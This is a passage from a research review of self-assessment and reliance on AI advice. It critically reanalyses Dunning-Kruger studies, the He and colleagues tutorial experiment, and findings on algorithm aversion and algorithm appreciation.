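| Kruger and Dunning's logic test | +50 | −18 |

None of the imaginary students has any insight into their own performance. The best students' guesses are more accurate only because optimistic guesses are closer to high scores.

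Luck can add to the effect. Suppose everyone is equally skilled at a 20-question test and has a 50% chance of getting each question right. Everyone would average ten right over many attempts, but on any one attempt the bottom quarter would average about 7.2 and the top quarter about 12.8. If everyone guesses that they got 12 right, the bottom quarter seems to overestimate by 4.8 and the top quarter to underestimate by 0.8, even though both groups are equally skilled.

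This happens because the researcher uses the same score twice, to rank people and to calculate their errors, which the British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls "double dipping". The researcher can avoid this by ranking people on one set of questions and calculating their errors on another. In the example, both groups would average ten on the new questions and overestimate by two.

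Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) point out in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* that the limits of the scale also matter, because a person who scores zero cannot underestimate their score.

### Replies to the objection

Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection. They argued that regression alone would make the top and bottom quarters equally inaccurate, whereas the bottom quarter's estimates were nearly four times as far off. But a general tendency to guess high would explain that difference, as the table shows.

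Their training experiment is a better reply. In it, 140 students attempted ten puzzles about rules and cards. For example, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over A and 4, though 7 is tempting. The bottom quarter solved 0.3 puzzles on average and thought they had solved 5.5. A random half of the students then spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such puzzles. Among the bottom quarter, those with training lowered their estimates of their earlier scores from 5.3 to 1.0, while those without it raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

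Regression to the mean cannot explain the difference between these randomly chosen groups. The experiment shows that people can recognise their errors once they learn the task, but not that missing knowledge explains most of the overestimation on ordinary tests, where people make various mistakes rather than repeating the same one.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated the logic and grammar tests with about 3,500 people each. They compared two models of how people estimate their scores. In both, people combine their prior belief about their ability with their impression of each answer. In one model, everyone has the same chance of misjudging whether an answer is right, while in the other that chance can fall as scores rise.

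The second model fitted better on both tests. For logic, it predicted a 50% chance of misjudging each answer for people with the lowest possible score and a 35% chance for people with a perfect score. The statistical evidence for this difference is strong because the sample is large, but the model reduced the squared error of its predictions by only 1.6%.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, reached a different conclusion about the cause. They gave 151 current and former university students 48 visual puzzles to measure skill and another 90 to measure performance, so that the same answers weren't used for both. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on the 90 puzzles. Poor performers' ratings distinguished less well between right and wrong answers, but about as well as their limited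 grasp of the puzzles allowed. They were also less confident on average than good performers, which contradicts the popular belief that incompetent people are arrogant.

McIntosh and colleagues then estimated how much each factor contributed to the pattern. Differences in performance produced it, and differences in self-insight slightly weakened it. The researchers concluded that the dual-burden explanation is wrong.

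Both studies found that low performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but they differ on whether this causes the overestimation. The shared finding matters more for AI advice, because low performers have the most to gain from good advice and know the least about when they need it. Overestimating themselves can also make them reject that advice, even if the overestimate is only a hopeful guess. The cause of the overestimation matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If people are guessing, telling them their score may be enough, but if they can't recognise their errors, they may have to learn the task.

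### Estimating a score achieved with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge their own performance when they use AI. They gave 246 people 20 LSAT logic problems and a chat window with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Participants had to consult it at least once per problem. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had solved using the AI, how many they would have solved without it, and how many it would have solved alone.

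| Score out of 20 | Participants' average estimate | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 11.6 | 9.5 (Jansen's participants) |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Person with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |

The paper reports that using the AI raised scores by three points and that participants overestimated their scores by four, but both differences are about 3.5. Participants did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone. Before they saw any problems, they predicted a score of 16.0 with its help, so their final estimate of 16.5 may reflect their expectations more than how the task went.

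The researchers classed 59% of participants as having a high level of trust in the chatbot, based on descriptions of use such as pasting in questions and accepting the answers uncritically. In Aalto University's news article *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says there was usually just one interaction per question. However, the 246 participants sent 11,944 prompts, or 2.4 per problem. About three-quarters of these prompts were copies of all or part of the problem, so many people may have pasted one problem in several pieces.

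Participants were slightly more confident in their right answers (82 out of 100) than in their wrong ones (77). Fernandes and colleagues summarised this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person was more confident in one of their right answers than in one of their wrong answers, each picked at random. Participants averaged 0.62, compared with 0.5 for chance.

### What the comparison groups show

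The first experiment had no group without AI, so Fernandes and colleagues compared its participants with the 3,543 people who had taken Jansen's logic test. Those people scored 9.45 on average and estimated their score at 10.86. They overestimated by 1.4 points, compared with 3.5 points for the participants who used AI. But the two groups took part in different studies years apart, so AI was not the only difference between them.

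The second experiment, with 452 people, included a group without AI. Participants in both groups expected extra payment for accurately estimating their score.

| Group | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

People using AI again performed better and again overestimated their performance, but people without AI overestimated theirs just as much. Confidence also distinguished right from wrong answers about equally well in both groups (an AUC of 0.61 without AI and 0.62 with it). This better comparison therefore provides no evidence that using ChatGPT made people's self-assessment worse. However, the researchers removed 43 people from the group without AI and only five from the group with AI, mostly for finishing too quickly, which may have affected the comparison.

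Other evidence is mixed. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, confidence matched accuracy most closely among people who made diagnostic decisions unaided. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants underestimated their scores on a final test by between 0.5 and 0.9 questions, with no significant differences between the group without AI and the four groups with it. People who use AI therefore don't always overestimate their performance. Whether they do also depends on how good the AI is, since an estimate of 17 out of 20 would be too low for someone using a model that solves nearly every problem.

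### Why the usual pattern disappeared

Fernandes and colleagues used a model to separate a general tendency to overestimate from a weak link between people's estimates and their skill. Each person has a skill level θ, and Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion. The model's expected scores are

actual score = 20 × Φ(θ)

estimated score = 20 × Φ((θ + b) ÷ σ)

A bias, b, above zero raises everyone's estimate. The noise, σ, controls how closely estimates follow skill. When σ is above 1, estimates move towards the middle of the scale, so low performers overestimate more and high performers may underestimate. Fernandes and colleagues count the result as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

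For the first experiment, they estimated b = 0.45 and σ = 1.01 with AI, and b = 0.23 and σ = 1.78 for Jansen's participants. These values give the following estimates:

| Actual score | Expected estimate without AI | Expected estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 15 | 13.9 | 17.3 |

Without AI, low scorers overestimate their performance and high scorers underestimate theirs, whereas with AI everyone overestimates. The second experiment found a similar contrast in σ (1.13 with AI and 1.53 without). The value with AI was not clearly different from 1, but its plausible range was 0.93 to 1.36, so a weaker version of the effect could still be present.

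The pattern still appeared in the raw scores. In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group using AI overestimated its score by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. In the model, this difference comes from the general bias and the limits of the scale.

It is also unclear who counts as a "low performer" when everyone uses the same chatbot. More than half of the participants in the first experiment scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. If people mostly copy ChatGPT, their scores depend more on its answers and on luck than on their own logical ability. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made participants equally skilled and equally unaware. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a conceptual paper, makes the related argument that the quality of work done with AI no longer tracks a person's own competence. To test whether unskilled people are worse at judging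 their results with AI, researchers would need to measure people's skill without AI.

### AI literacy and overestimation

Participants who used AI also rated their own AI literacy on a three-part questionnaire. The table shows how strongly each part correlated with overestimation.

| Part of the questionnaire | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | .21 | .20 |
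| Critical appraisal | .10 | .14 |
| Practical application | .05 | .09 |

People who reported more technical understanding thought they had scored better, although they had not. The relationship is small. In the first experiment, a person one standard deviation above average in reported technical understanding would overestimate their score by about 0.8 of a question more than an average person. In the second, people who reported more technical understanding were also worse at judging which of their answers were right (r = −.21).

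Welsch says that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence", but the experiments can't establish causation because nobody was randomly assigned to learn about AI. As with other self-rated literacy scores, the ratings may partly measure confidence. A habit of rating oneself highly would then produce the correlation even if knowing about AI had no effect.

The second experiment could have tested this explanation, but only the group with AI completed the questionnaire. If self-rated AI literacy had also predicted overestimation among people working without AI, a general habit of generous self-rating would be the more likely cause. A stronger test would be to teach a random half of the participants about AI, use a knowledge test to check what they learned, and compare how accurately the two halves judged their scores.

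### Overrating oneself and overrating the joint result

Overconfidence can increase or reduce reliance on AI, depending on what people are overconfident about. People who overrate themselves relative to the AI keep answers they should change. In a study by He and colleagues, participants who overestimated their performance on logic questions under-relied on the AI in this way, and the researchers tried to correct this with a tutorial.

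The ChatGPT users expected the AI to beat them by about six points, when the real gap was about four, so they had no reason to reject its advice in favour of their own first guess. But they also expected about 3.5 wrong answers out of 20 when there were seven, which made checking seem less worthwhile than it was.

Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes and catches half of the errors. If a person's 20 answers contain seven errors, checking them all would take about 11 minutes per error caught. If the person estimates that there are only 3.5 errors, they would expect it to take about 23 minutes. Someone willing to spend 15 minutes to correct an error should therefore check, but would decide not to if they believed their own estimate.

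Fernandes and colleagues did not test this prediction about behaviour. They did not report whether people who overestimated their performance more also checked less, and without participants' initial answers, the researchers couldn't count how often the AI led someone to change a right answer to a wrong one. A two-stage experiment could measure both if it asked people to estimate their own accuracy, the AI's and their joint accuracy before they decided which answers to check.

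## The tutorial experiment on self-assessment

People who overrate themselves may reject advice that would have helped them, so showing them their own mistakes might help them use an AI better. He and colleagues tested this idea in the experiment that included the ulcer question. They gave some participants a short tutorial and measured whether it changed their self-assessment and their reliance on the AI.

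### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 314 people online and excluded 65 who failed an attention check, which left 249. These participants answered 16 logic questions in the two-stage procedure: a first batch of six, a middle set of four and a second batch of six. They earned £2.50, plus 10p for each correct final answer. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each batch.

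After each batch, participants rated their trust in the AI and estimated how many of the six questions they had got right with its help. The researchers compared this estimate with the actual score, so someone who estimated five and scored three had overestimated by two.

The tutorial took place during the middle four questions. After each final answer, participants learned whether they were right. If they were wrong, they saw the correct answer beside their own and the AI's, with a "contrastive" explanation of why the correct answer was right and why the chosen one was not. The researchers wrote these explanations by hand. For the ulcer question, such an explanation could point out that the physician already accepts that prescriptions are rarer at home, so a better system for reporting them adds little. The doubtful step is inferring fewer ulcers from fewer prescriptions, and equal access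 to prescriptions supports that step.

Participants without the tutorial answered the same four questions with AI advice but got no feedback. Both groups therefore had the same amount of practice.

The experiment also tested explanations of the AI's advice. Half the participants with the tutorial and half of those without it saw five highlighted phrases whenever the AI made a recommendation. A language-processing model called LogiFormer chose the phrases that supposedly mattered most to the recommended answer. There were four conditions, with 62 or 63 people in each.

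Kuiper (2022), in *Knowing Better Than the AI*, a master's thesis about the same 249 people, explains that the researchers simulated the AI's advice instead of taking it from LogiFormer. They chose at random which questions the AI would get wrong and which wrong answers it would recommend. LogiFormer could highlight phrases for any option, so both right and wrong recommendations came with highlights.

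The highlights did not significantly affect accuracy or reliance in the first batch, and did not strengthen the tutorial's effect. Only 35 of the 124 people who saw them rated them helpful or very helpful.

To make the two batches equally hard, the researchers used results from six people in a pilot study. Each batch had one question that none of the six had solved, one that a single person had solved, and so on, up to one that five had solved. Six people give only a rough measure of difficulty, but the researchers also randomized which batch came first, so any remaining difference should average out.

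### Overestimation and under-reliance

Over the two batches, participants got 41% of the questions right before advice and 57% with it, while the AI got 67%. The table groups participants by how they judged their score on the first batch, before anyone had seen the tutorial.

| First batch | Underestimated (72 people) | Accurate (76) | Overestimated (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with advice | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
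| Switch fraction | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| RAIR (accepting right advice) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR (rejecting wrong advice) | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

When they disagreed with the AI, people who overestimated their score switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who judged their score accurately. The overestimators also accepted much less of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate their performance under-rely on AI.

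The influence could also run from under-reliance to overestimation, because rejecting good advice lowers a person's score. Suppose two people each answer two questions correctly on their own, and the AI has the right answer to three that they got wrong. One accepts all three recommendations and scores five. The other rejects them and scores two. If both guess that they scored four, the first has underestimated their score and the second has overestimated it, even though they are equally skilled.

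The estimate also covered the final answers, to which both the person and the AI contributed, so it measures confidence in the joint result. Someone who copied every recommendation and believed the AI was always right would estimate six and score four, and would be classed as an overestimator despite relying on the AI completely. Participants also compared themselves with other participants, but they never estimated the AI's score, so the experiment did not measure whether overestimators thought they were better than the AI.

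Underestimators had the highest accuracy, which is odd if accurate self-assessment leads to good decisions. He and colleagues acknowledge that it did not lead to the best reliance on the AI. The way they formed the groups can explain this, because among people who give the same estimate, those with the highest scores are underestimators by definition.

He and colleagues also checked for the Dunning-Kruger effect. Of the 63 lowest scorers, 46 overestimated their performance, compared with seven of the 63 highest scorers. As in other studies of the effect, they used the same score to rank people and to calculate their errors, so luck contributes to the contrast. The lowest scorers also relied less on the AI, but here too the direction of cause is unclear, because accepting the AI's right answers raises a person's score.

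In a better test, people would estimate their unaided score on one set of questions, and their reliance on the advice would then be measured on another. That way, their use of the advice could not affect whether they counted as overestimators.

### Changes after the tutorial

To test the tutorial, He and colleagues looked at the 87 people who received it and had misjudged their first score. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions on the first batch and 1.14 on the second. The improvement was statistically significant both for those who had overestimated their score and for those who had underestimated it.

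Their reliance did not improve overall, but the two groups changed in opposite directions:

| | Underestimators (37 people), first batch | Second batch | Overestimators (50 people), first batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with advice | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Switch fraction | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| RAIR | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| RSR | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

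The underestimators' losses in accuracy, RAIR and RSR were all significant, but the overestimators' gains were not significant at the strict threshold of p = .0125, which the researchers used because they were testing four hypotheses.

These p-values come from one-sided tests, which detect a change in only one direction. The researchers tested for improvement among overestimators and for decline among underestimators, although they had hypothesized that the tutorial would help both groups. Ordinary two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. The underestimators' losses would still be significant or nearly so, but the evidence for the overestimators' gains would be even weaker.

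Trust in the AI barely changed, from 2.996 to 3.016 on a five-point scale. He and colleagues take this to mean that the tutorial changed how people saw their own competence but not their trust in the AI.

The researchers offer two explanations for the underestimators' decline. One is illusory superiority, in which people who learn they did better than they thought may conclude that they are also better than the AI. The other is algorithm aversion, since the tutorial showed people some of the AI's mistakes, which could have made them less willing to follow its advice.

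Both explanations, feeling superior to the AI and disliking it, imply that underestimators became less willing to follow it. But they switched to its answer about as often after the tutorial (48% of disagreements) as before it (47%). They followed different recommendations, accepting less correct advice and more incorrect advice, and neither explanation obviously accounts for that.

### What chance alone would produce

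The researchers formed the groups using scores from only six questions, and luck has a large effect on scores from so short a test. Someone with a 60% chance of getting each question right will sometimes get all six, but can expect to get 3.6 of the next six. This regression to the mean would happen without any tutorial.

Imagine that everyone in the experiment has this 60% chance on every question and always guesses that they scored four. Nobody differs in skill or self-knowledge, and nobody learns anything between the batches. The results would be:

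| Group after the first batch | Share of people | Average first score | Expected second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimators | 23% | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Accurate | 31% | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Overestimators | 46% | 2.5 | 3.6 |

In the imaginary case, underestimators would seem to get much worse and overestimators much better. In the real experiment, underestimators who had the tutorial went from about 4.4 right answers to 3.3, and overestimators went from 2.8 to 3.1. The accuracy gap between them shrank from 27 percentage points to four. Real people differ in skill, so overestimators would probably not catch up completely, and they did improve less than in the imaginary case. But regression to the mean predicts the direction of both changes.

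It can also explain why the underestimators' choices got worse while their rate of switching stayed the same. People get a high score partly because they happen to accept the right recommendations and reject the wrong ones, and they can't expect the same luck on new questions.

The improvement in self-assessment has a similar problem, because the analysis left out people who had judged their first score exactly. There were 37 of them among the 124 people who had the tutorial. If they are included, with an error of zero, the average error on the first batch is

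87 × 1.67 ÷ 124 = 1.17 questions.

If people's errors on one batch were unrelated to their errors on the next, the 87 people who misjudged their first score would have had an average error of about 1.17 on the second batch, even if they had learned nothing from the tutorial. Their actual average was 1.14.

He and colleagues also report that self-assessment and performance changed together. Among overestimators, the correlation between the change in self-assessment and the change in accuracy was −.77, and among underestimators it was −.51. From the first of these they conclude that better self-assessment accounted for 59% of the overestimators' improvement in accuracy. But they defined self-assessment as the estimated score minus the actual score, so

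change in self-assessment = change in estimate − change in actual score.

The actual score is therefore part of both variables. If someone gives the same estimate twice and scores two points higher the second time, their overestimate falls by exactly two points. If everyone repeated their first estimate, the correlation would be −1, although nobody's view of themselves had changed. If people's estimates changed at random by as much as their scores did, the correlation would be about −.71. A correlation of −.77 is no evidence that better self-knowledge improved anyone's decisions.

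RSR is particularly unreliable here because it is calculated from at most two cases per batch. Kuiper notes that many participants had only one or none. At an average unaided accuracy of 41%, about a third would have none. The test statistics in the thesis match the full number of participants, so people without a usable case must have received some value. If that value was zero, which seems most likely, someone who got both questions wrong alone would get the same score as someone who gave up two right answers. Bad luck on two questions could then produce much of the underestimators' fall in RSR from 0.72 to 0.30.

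### People who had no tutorial

Looking at people who misjudged their first score but never had the tutorial is the direct way to separate the tutorial's effect from chance. The 2023 paper compares participants with and without the tutorial on the second batch, but not on how much their self-assessment improved. Kuiper's thesis makes that comparison, covering the same 87 people and another 86 who had no tutorial.

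| | With tutorial, first batch | Second batch | Without tutorial, first batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated score | 1.67 | 1.14 | 1.69 | 1.22 |
| Accuracy with advice | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Switch fraction | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| RAIR | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| RSR | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The first-batch figures for people without the tutorial follow from the other averages that Kuiper reports.

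Self-assessment improved almost as much without the tutorial as with it. The average error fell by 0.53 of a question with the tutorial and by 0.47 without it, a difference that is far from significant (p = .76). Kuiper writes that it is unclear whether the tutorial or a general learning effect caused the improvement. Regression to the mean is another possible cause and, by the calculation above, could account for nearly all of the improvement. The paper's claim that the tutorial was highly effective at correcting self-assessment therefore has little support. The tutorial may still have a modest benefit, since the difference is uncertain by about 0.4 of a question either way.

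On the second batch, people with the tutorial were about four percentage points less accurate than people without it, which is also not a significant difference (p = .25). A rough 95% confidence interval runs from ten points worse to two points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

The 2023 paper made a similar comparison with all 249 participants and again found no significant effect of the tutorial on accuracy or reliance. The smallest p-value was .031, for RAIR, which is below the usual threshold of .05 but not the stricter one. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial's benefits for overestimators and its harm to underestimators cancelled each other out. That is possible, but a tutorial with no effect would also produce no overall difference, and regression to the mean would still make the two groups appear to move in opposite directions.

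The tutorial may have made people slightly less willing to accept advice, if it affected reliance at all. Between the batches, RAIR rose from 0.43 to 0.52 among people without the tutorial, as they accepted more of the right advice, but fell slightly among people who had it. People with the tutorial also trusted the AI less after the second batch, rating it 3.02 out of five on average, compared with 3.32 among people without it (p = .0085). The 2023 paper leaves out this comparison and reports only that trust did not change among people who had the tutorial.

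The lower trust would fit the algorithm aversion explanation, but as an effect on participants in general, not just underestimators. It would mean that trust normally grows as people work with the AI and that the tutorial prevented this. Kuiper suggests that people may have found the tutorial tedious. Or the group without the tutorial may have trusted the AI more from the start, which can't be ruled out because Kuiper does not report their trust after the first batch.

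Another weakness of the comparison is that, according to Kuiper, the researchers ran the four conditions one after another. Random assignment would have been safer, because the people available on one day may differ from those available on another. The two groups did perform similarly on the first batch, which is somewhat reassuring.

Neither the paper nor the thesis shows what happened to underestimators who had no tutorial. If their accuracy also fell by about 18 percentage points, the tutorial did not harm underestimators. If it fell by much less, the researchers' concern is justified.

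### What the tutorial taught

The tutorial may have misled people about the AI's accuracy. The AI was right on two of the four tutorial questions (50%), but on 67% of the questions in the two batches. He and colleagues mention in their discussion that participants saw the AI make one mistake, but the researchers had set it to make two.

The difference matters for someone deciding whether to switch. Suppose a person is right 41% of the time alone and their errors are independent of the AI's. When they disagree and one of them is right, it will be the AI about 74% of the time if its accuracy is 67%, but 59% of the time if its accuracy is 50%. A participant who treated the tutorial as a fair sample would therefore have good reason to become more sceptical, and would reject more correct advice. That would be a sensible response to unrepresentative evidence and would not require an irrational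 dislike of algorithms.

People without the tutorial saw the same two wrong recommendations but did not learn that the AI was wrong. This could explain why they later trusted the AI more and accepted more of its right answers. A tutorial in which the AI was right on four of six questions would avoid the problem.

The lessons about logic may also have been too narrow. In Kruger and Dunning's training experiment, students learned a method that worked on every puzzle in the test, whereas He and colleagues' participants read about mistakes in individual arguments. Someone who learns why a reporting system does not support a claim about ulcers may be no better at finding the flaw in an argument about something else. Participants also saw an explanation only after a wrong answer, so those who made few mistakes received little instruction.

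Feedback on four questions is also a poor guide to a person's ability. Someone with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly has about an 18% chance of getting no more than one right, which would probably leave them too pessimistic after the tutorial, and a 13% chance of getting all four right, which would probably leave them too optimistic.

### Advice for later tutorials

He and colleagues recommend that tutorials show the strengths and weaknesses of both the user and the AI. A tutorial that reveals only the user's mistakes could make a capable person too deferential, and one that reveals only the AI's could make people reject good advice. For the logic questions, a balanced tutorial might include some arguments that people usually judge well and the AI gets wrong, and others where the reverse is true. This advice makes sense because people have to compare themselves with the AI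 to decide whose answer to use. But He and colleagues did not test such a tutorial, and the harm to people who underestimated themselves, which prompted the advice, may not have been real.

They also recommend checking a tutorial carefully before giving it to a broad range of people, and suggest personalising tutorials, using overestimation to identify who needs help. Six questions are too few for this. In the imaginary case above, where everyone is identical, 46% of people would still be classed as overestimators and 23% as underestimators on the first batch, and many would change groups on the next. For a person with 60% accuracy, chance typically moves the score by about 20 percentage points on six questions and about six percentage points on 60 questions. A personalised system would need many more answers from each user, or would have to combine the score with other information about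 their skill.

The doctoral thesis *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) reprints the experiment and still concludes that people who misjudge their own competence may under-rely on AI. The reprint uses the same participants and data, so it is not a replication. The same research group tried another approach in *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju). Participants in that study debugged the AI instead of receiving feedback on their own mistakes, so it did not retest the tutorial either.

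In February 2025, the original team released its data and analysis scripts as *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2023 paper "Knowing About Knowing"*. Other researchers could use these to compare underestimators who had the tutorial with those who did not, and do the same for overestimators, so they may not need a new experiment.

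## Learning from performance feedback

The four tutorial questions in the logic experiment were too few to show people how good they or the AI were. People who use an AI for longer can learn more, but what they learn depends on the kind of feedback they get.

### Four kinds of feedback

Stated accuracy is a figure people receive before they use an AI, such as "right on 90% of test cases". Observed accuracy is how often the AI is right on the cases they use it for. Case-by-case feedback reveals the correct answer after each decision. A person's own score shows how often they were right.

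An AI's stated accuracy often comes from hundreds of cases, but these may differ from the user's. For example, an AI that detects skin cancer in sharp hospital photographs may do worse on phone pictures. The accuracy users observe for themselves comes from the kind of case they deal with, but usually from far fewer cases. Neither figure is much use unless users know their own accuracy, because they need to judge whether the AI is better than they are.

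These three figures can help people decide how readily to accept advice, but only case-by-case feedback can also teach them which advice to accept. For example, an app that names plants from photographs might be right on 95% of plants in flower but only 20% of seedlings. If one photograph in five shows a seedling, its overall accuracy is 80%. A gardener who is right 60% of the time on both kinds would score 80% by always following the app. If the gardener learns from the correct answers to ignore the app on seedlings, the score rises to 88%.

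Case-by-case feedback is often incomplete. A lender finds out whether approved borrowers repay their loans, but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Algorithm aversion

Seeing an AI's mistakes can also put people off a good adviser. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five studies of this effect. In one, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used eight facts about each former student, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how the student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

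One group first saw how 15 of the model's predictions turned out. Another made 15 predictions and saw how their own turned out, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then made a single choice of whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten new students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the true value earned $1.

People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not, although choosing it would have earned them more ($1.78 on average, compared with $1.38). The same happened in two studies where people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, even though participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also happened when people chose between the model and another participant.

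Of the 741 people across the five studies who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model do better. In three of the four studies with a comparison group, even these 610 chose the model significantly less often than people who had never seen its results. In the fourth, the difference was not significant (p = .111).

After the admissions task, participants estimated how many of the predictions fell within five percentiles of the truth. The bottom row of the table follows from the payments.

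| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of results | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Their own results | 47.6% | 27.2% |
| The model's results | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Both sets of results | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| Actual accuracy | 17.8% | 13.8% |

Participants in every group overestimated both the model's performance and their own. Among those who had seen the model's results, estimates of its performance were lower and more accurate. Losing some confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err is therefore not a bias in itself. But people who saw only the model's results had no similar evidence about their own errors, so they rated themselves above it.

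Feedback made people's beliefs more accurate but their choices worse. People who saw both the model's and the human's results estimated the model's lead at about five percentage points, close to the actual four, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. These averages can hide differences between people, but Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

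One possible explanation is that people think they are better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, as participants in the airline studies did. They may then see their own error as a step towards doing better and the model's error as a permanent fault. Another explanation is that people want a chance of a perfect prediction and think only a human can make one, but the studies do not support this, because every group thought the model more likely than the human to be exactly right. The researchers collected these ratings only for exploration, so the first explanation remains a guess.

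### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds, and then guessed again. Some read that the advice was the average of other people's estimates, while others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average.

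In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people moved 45% of the way towards advice they thought came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. The pattern was similar when participants predicted song popularity (37% against 21%) and whether one person would find another attractive (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction results, and these researchers expected people to give more weight to advice from humans.

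People can value advice from algorithms more than advice from other people and still rely on it too little. Participants estimating a person's weight from a photograph received advice close to the true weight of 164 pounds, so they would have done best by adopting it almost exactly. On average, they moved less than halfway toward it, even when they thought it came from an algorithm.

Professionals were less receptive to advice. Logg and colleagues asked 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public to make forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The professionals gave advice little weight, whether or not it came from an algorithm. When it did, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

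### What may reconcile the two findings

The most obvious difference between the appreciation and aversion studies is that participants in the appreciation studies never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the aversion studies who had not seen any results either preferred the model or had no clear preference.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgement or someone else's. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had seen no results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when it was their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be confidence in one's own judgement.

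Performance information can also make an algorithm more attractive. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) re-examined research by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, who had concluded that patients always prefer a human. In the data, patients preferred a human only when the human and the AI had equally good records, and chose the AI when they knew it had performed better.

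This seems to conflict with the admissions study, where people avoided a model they had seen do better. Possibly, people who read a summary learn who is better without seeing any errors, whereas people who watch 15 predictions see each error. Neither project compared the two ways of presenting the same record.

Timing cannot explain every result. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people continued to prefer a computer's advice after seeing it err. The aversion studies also asked people to choose in advance one source to use for every case, so they show when people give up on an adviser altogether rather than when they reject a particular recommendation after reading it.

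### Stated and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied what happens when people's experience with a model contradicts the accuracy they were led to expect. The 1,994 participants predicted whether someone on a speed date would want to see the other person again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some read beforehand that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others received no figure. All saw the same model predictions about the same 40 dates.

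After 20 dates, a screen showed participants their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%. Before this screen, participants who had been told the model was more accurate switched to its answer more often and reported more trust in it. Afterwards, the stated accuracy still had an effect, but a smaller one. Paying some participants 10 cents for each right answer made no significant difference.

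Yin and colleagues then varied the observed accuracy. The stated accuracy still mattered when the model got all of the first 20 dates right, but it had at most a very small effect when the model got only 55% right. A further experiment showed that observed accuracy affected trust regardless of the stated accuracy.

People seem to have combined the stated and observed accuracy in a reasonable way. A model with a true accuracy of 70% has about a 24% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 dates right, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right. An observed accuracy of 80% is therefore compatible with either stated figure. But a model with a true accuracy of 90% has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting 11 or fewer right, so people who saw 55% had good reason to disregard a high stated figure.

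In an exploratory analysis, people seemed to compare the model's score with their own and to trust the model more if it had done better, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. An inflated accuracy claim could therefore make people reject a useful AI, even one that outperforms them.

The feedback screen showed only totals, so participants never learned which predictions were right. This feedback could change how readily they followed the model, but it gave them little help in telling its good predictions from its bad ones.

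### Judging an AI by whether it agrees

Many users never learn how accurate an AI is. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three randomised experiments on how people in this situation decide whether to rely on a model. Their reliance depended on how often the model agreed with them on cases where they felt confident.

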